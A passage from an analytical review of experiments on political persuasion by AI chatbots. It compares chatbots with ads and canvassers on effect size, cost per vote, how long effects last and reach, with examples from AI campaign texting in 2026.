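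In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared a conversation with an AI to a 200-word message by the same AI, as part of a project with 76,977 British participants. The conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 scale points (41%) with GPT-4o and by 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. The message, which takes about a minute to read, had roughly two thirds of the effect of the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

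Those nine minutes gave the AI room for many more claims, so the test does not separate interaction from content. Several smaller studies kept the content more nearly equal, and they found no clear advantage for conversation:

- Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared six-turn conversations with single messages by GPT-4 on immigration and schools. The main arguments were much the same in both, and all the versions moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of two points.
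- Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, gave the same list of arguments to GPT-4o, to people who could earn a $1 bonus for persuading someone, and to readers as plain text. The aim was to move people towards the middle on immigration. The three methods did not differ significantly, and the plain text produced the largest shift. With fewer than 300 people per group, however, the study could have missed a modest difference.
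- *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) found no significant difference between a chatbot and a single message about cancer screening, although people chose to spend much longer with the chatbot.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found no significant difference between interactive conversations and single messages when it compared AI with human persuaders. However, it included only four interactive cases and eight single messages, too few to settle the question.

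Conversations may persuade mainly because they give the AI more opportunities to present evidence, which would explain these results. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence increased its effect by 27%, compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to imitate deep canvassing made it less persuasive. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that Lin and colleagues' bots lost much of their effect when they could not cite facts.

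Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. They gave half of their chatbots the same instruction to use facts, word for word, and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Chen and colleagues also suspect that forbidding a chatbot to use facts makes it worse at conversation generally, in which case Lin and colleagues' test would exaggerate how much the facts matter. The amount of content explains the AI's lead over human typists well, but that it also explains the lead over ads is still a plausible guess. To test that guess, researchers would have to compare a chatbot with an ad that makes as many claims.

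The explanation may not matter much to a campaign choosing between the two, because nobody would slow a chatbot down to human speed in a real election, and a 30-second ad cannot hold 37 claims. But it means the chatbot's advantage depends on people reading several hundred words, which participants in these experiments were paid to do.

### No direct comparison on candidates

The direct comparisons with ads and canvassers concern policies or donations. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some voters to a chatbot and others to an ad or canvasser, then compared which candidate they preferred. Lin and colleagues measured candidate preference but assigned people only to chatbots. Argyle and colleagues included support for a candidate among their secondary outcomes but compared AI messages with one another, not with a campaign's messages. Hackenburg and colleagues list candidate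 choice among the higher-stakes outcomes that researchers still need to test.

It is hard to predict how such a test would turn out. If chatbots are more persuasive because they supply information, their advantage should be smaller in a presidential race, where voters already know more. Yet in the indirect comparisons, chatbots are two to four times as persuasive as presidential ads, while in the direct comparison on immigration the ratio is only one and a half. Perhaps ads lose even more of their effect than chatbots do when voters know the candidates well. It is at least as likely that the indirect comparisons overstate the chatbots' advantage because they take their benchmarks from other studies.

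Campaigns are already using AI to text voters. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that Convos, a company that sells AI-powered texting, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had about 50 by July 2026. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, Convos and a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text undecided voters on behalf of Chris Taylor, a candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court. A campaign like that could run the missing experiment comparing chatbots with canvassers by randomly assigning voters to one or the other.

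## Reaching voters, lasting effects and cost per vote

Everyone in the chatbot experiments had already agreed to take part, usually for money, but a campaign has to find its own audience. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, in which a voter receives a message and then decides whether to accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* applies this idea to chatbots. An experiment that forces exposure guarantees that people receive the message, so it measures only acceptance.

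Leaving out whether voters receive the message exaggerates the effect of chatbots more than that of ads. A non-skippable YouTube ad plays before the video the viewer came to watch, whereas a chatbot conversation happens only if the voter starts typing and continues.

### Getting people to talk to a chatbot

The researchers who proposed this framework spent $199.74 on Meta ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot, which led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. They then offered $1 for taking part, spending $96.35 on ads and $168 on gift cards. Of the 8,253 people who saw this offer, 102 started a conversation and only 73, less than 1%, sent a second message.

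Recruiting people on Prolific was easier. A conversation there cost about $2.39, including the participant's payment, the platform's fee and the cost of running the model. But Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and they signed up to take part in studies.

Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that campaigns could easily recreate their experiments with unpaid participants. The median conversation in those experiments lasted 14 minutes. They point out that digital messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how strongly they persuade each person.

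Many people already talk to chatbots about politics without a campaign asking them to. About half of American adults use chatbots, and millions turn to AI for election information, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). These conversations could give a great deal of influence to the companies that decide how the chatbots answer, but they do little for a candidate's campaign, which has no control over the answers.

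### What a vote costs

The framework paper estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ads. A persuaded voter here means one more supporter of the immigrant tuition policy five weeks after the message.

The ad estimate starts from the three-minute video of a teacher, which still raised support for the policy by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. Participants had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention, so the researchers expected a smaller effect in real life. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what fraction of the effect, called the deflator, would remain in a non-skippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%.

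The researchers used the 1% figure, which leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one changed answer for every 2,000 views. At $50 per 1,000 views, a price practitioners gave for the 2024 election, those views cost $100.

The chatbot estimate uses the full 5-point effect, or one changed answer for every 20 conversations. Each conversation cost between $2.39 on Prolific and $3.68 through the unpaid Meta ads, so 20 cost $48 to $74.

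Chatbots look cheaper because the estimate removes 99% of the ad's effect and none of the chatbot's. The researchers acknowledge this, and chose the lowest deflator because campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. That is a reasonable way to avoid overrating ads, but it means the comparison favors chatbots. Only the first row below comes from the paper; the others are new calculations from the same inputs.

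| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per vote, ads | Cost per vote, chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Ads 1%, chatbots 100% | $100 | $48–74 |
| Ads 14%, chatbots 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $340–530 |
| Both 1% | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

One conversation costs as much as 48 to 74 ad views. If the same share of both effects lasts, a conversation has to be 48 to 74 times as persuasive as an ad view to be as cost-effective. Even the fourfold advantage cited in news reports is far too small.

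Applying the same 14% deflator to both probably discounts chatbots too much, though. The deflator partly accounts for viewers who look away from ads, but someone who is typing replies is paying attention. The price of a conversation also already includes the cost of showing the invitation to people who ignored it, so applying the deflator to chatbots partly counts inattention twice.

Some reduction is still justified, because the transcripts showed that people on Prolific engaged more willingly than people who came through Meta. The researchers also counted anyone who wrote a single message as having had a full conversation. Counting only the paid Meta conversations with at least two messages raises the cost per vote from $53 to about $73.

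Chatbots probably cost between $48 and $530 per vote, and ads are cheaper across that range if the median expert estimate is right. Even if the chatbot's effect is not reduced at all, chatbots are cheaper only if less than about 2% of the ad's effect remains.

Better models would not easily reverse this. The 5 points come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Chen and colleagues later found that newer models were about one and a half times as persuasive as an ad. But even if a chatbot were four times as persuasive as the video and kept its full effect outside the experiment, a vote would cost $12 to $18, still more than $7. Cheaper computing would not help much either, because running the model cost only about five cents per conversation, and nearly all the money went on getting people to talk to it.

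The $7 figure is hard to believe as the cost of a real vote, since it implies that $1 million would win about 140,000 votes. It comes from a policy question rather than a candidate race, and from an unusually persuasive video.

A rough calculation for a presidential race gives more believable prices. Coppock and colleagues' ads moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points in survey experiments, and 14% of that is about 0.1 points, close to the 0.13 that Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact in the field. At $50 per 1,000 views, a vote gained through ads would cost about $50. Lin and colleagues' American chatbots moved vote choice by roughly 1.1 to 1.5 points. At $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation, that comes to $160 to $335 per vote, even without reducing the chatbot effect as we did the ad effect. The ad effect is uncertain enough that the true cost per vote from ads could be far higher,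 but these figures give no reason to expect chatbots to be cheaper.

The number of votes each method could win also matters. The framework's researchers estimate that a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes, while chatbot conversations with every American on Prolific would win 5,500. Showing the paid Meta invitation to 130 million adults would win 57,000, but the lower YouTube figure again assumes that only 1% of the effect survives. With the median deflator applied to both, the YouTube ads would win about 290,000 votes and the Meta conversations about 8,000, which fits the researchers' conclusion that ads are easier to scale. The response to the Meta ads may also have been unusually good, because a university ran them and people tend to respond more to universities than to other sponsors.

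### How long the effects last

Of the 5,198 people in the December 2024 experiment, 3,412 answered the same questions five weeks later. The chatbot's effect had fallen from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points and the video's from 0.349 to 0.196. Both kept a little over half of their effect, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that a conversation's effect lasts longer than a good video's. The later experiment with real campaign ads had no follow-up, and the effect of a 30-second ad may fade faster than that of a three-minute story.

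Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer. In September 2026 they contacted everyone who had taken part in their experiments, and 2,782 people from the three studies of political attitudes rated their agreement again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| | Right after the conversation (scale points) | 5 to 10 months later (scale points) | 95% confidence interval, later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
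| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI was still more persuasive than the humans, but its lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation study, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, and roughly a third of the original participants in the attitude studies did not return. But return rates were similar for people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers adjusted for who came back.

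An effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear. The AI also kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, which counts against the idea that long, rapid replies win only shallow agreement that soon disappears. The fading is still a problem for a campaign, because the AI lost about 85% of its effect, and Lin and colleagues' American chatbots lost two thirds of theirs within a month. Talking to voters in the final week would avoid most of this fading, but in general elections that is when ordinary campaign contact persuades least.

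Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but neither follow-up tested this. Holding several conversations would also multiply the cost of getting people to talk to the chatbot.

### From opinions to political action

A changed opinion helps a campaign only if the person acts on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to consider signing real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Compared with a non-political chat, talking with an AI that argued for the petition raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

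These are large effects on behavior, but the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. A prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies had an effect of 23.7 points.

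The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, but they compared only 15 versions of the AI in one experiment and eight in the other. With so few versions, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation, especially since all the strategies in the second experiment had fairly similar effects on signing.

Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. For a campaign, an AI might therefore be more useful for getting supporters to act than for winning over opponents. But Lin and colleagues' bots had little effect on how likely people said they were to vote, and signing a petition right after the conversation takes much less effort than voting weeks later.

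### Chatbots in the 2026 campaigns

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some campaigns used AI to text voters in the 2026 midterms to learn what they cared about, while others used it to try to change their minds. Texting is a cheap way for campaigns to invite people to talk, but few accept.

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court race, Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). That is about 0.9%, almost the same as the share of people who held a two-message conversation after seeing the paid Meta ad. If a text costs two or three cents (an assumption, not a reported price), each reply cost between $2.20 and $3.30, which is also similar to the cost for the Meta ad.

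Companies that sell the technology report higher reply rates. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that 5 to 10% of people respond. Santalucia also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every 100 texts. Both figures can be true if many replies never turn into conversations.

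Taylor won easily in Wisconsin, but the chatbot's effect is unknown because there was no control group. If the 10,000 conversations had worked as well as those in the tuition experiment, they would have won about 500 votes. Ordinary campaign texts raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. The same effect on 1.1 million people would bring out 2,750 extra voters, though not all of them would vote for the sender's candidate.

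Some of the people who never reply may also think worse of the campaign. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) told 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about a campaign's plan to contact voters. The campaign always disagreed with the participant on an issue the participant cared about. The researchers varied whether a human or an AI would make contact, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

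On seven-point scales, people rated AI contact more than half a point less acceptable than human contact, and they rated the organisation behind it lower by about as much. They also said they would be more inclined to avoid the campaign in future, but they were just as willing to talk to an AI as to a human. People judged contact more harshly when it openly aimed to persuade them, and this reaction was no stronger when the contact came from an AI.

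These people read a description rather than receiving a message, so their answers may not predict how they would behave. Their average willingness to talk was near the middle of the scale, which is hard to reconcile with a reply rate of 1%. But even a slight backlash would matter in a programme like Wisconsin's. If the chatbot won 500 votes, losing one vote for about every 2,200 people who did not reply would cancel the gain.

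The midterms do not appear to have produced a field experiment with a campaign chatbot yet. Two weeks after the election, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still listed the technology's effectiveness as an open question.

Kalla and Broockman's canvassing experiments suggest a way to test whether a chatbot changes votes. A campaign could text voters, wait for replies, then randomly assign the people who reply to a chatbot that argues for the candidate or one that talks about something else. With 10,000 replies, an effect of 5 percentage points would be easy to detect, provided that most of those people also answered a survey afterwards. Comparing everyone texted with voters who weren't texted would take far more data. If 1% reply and 5% of those change their vote, the average effect on everyone texted is 0.05 percentage points, and detecting that reliably would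 require data on the choices of roughly 30 million voters.
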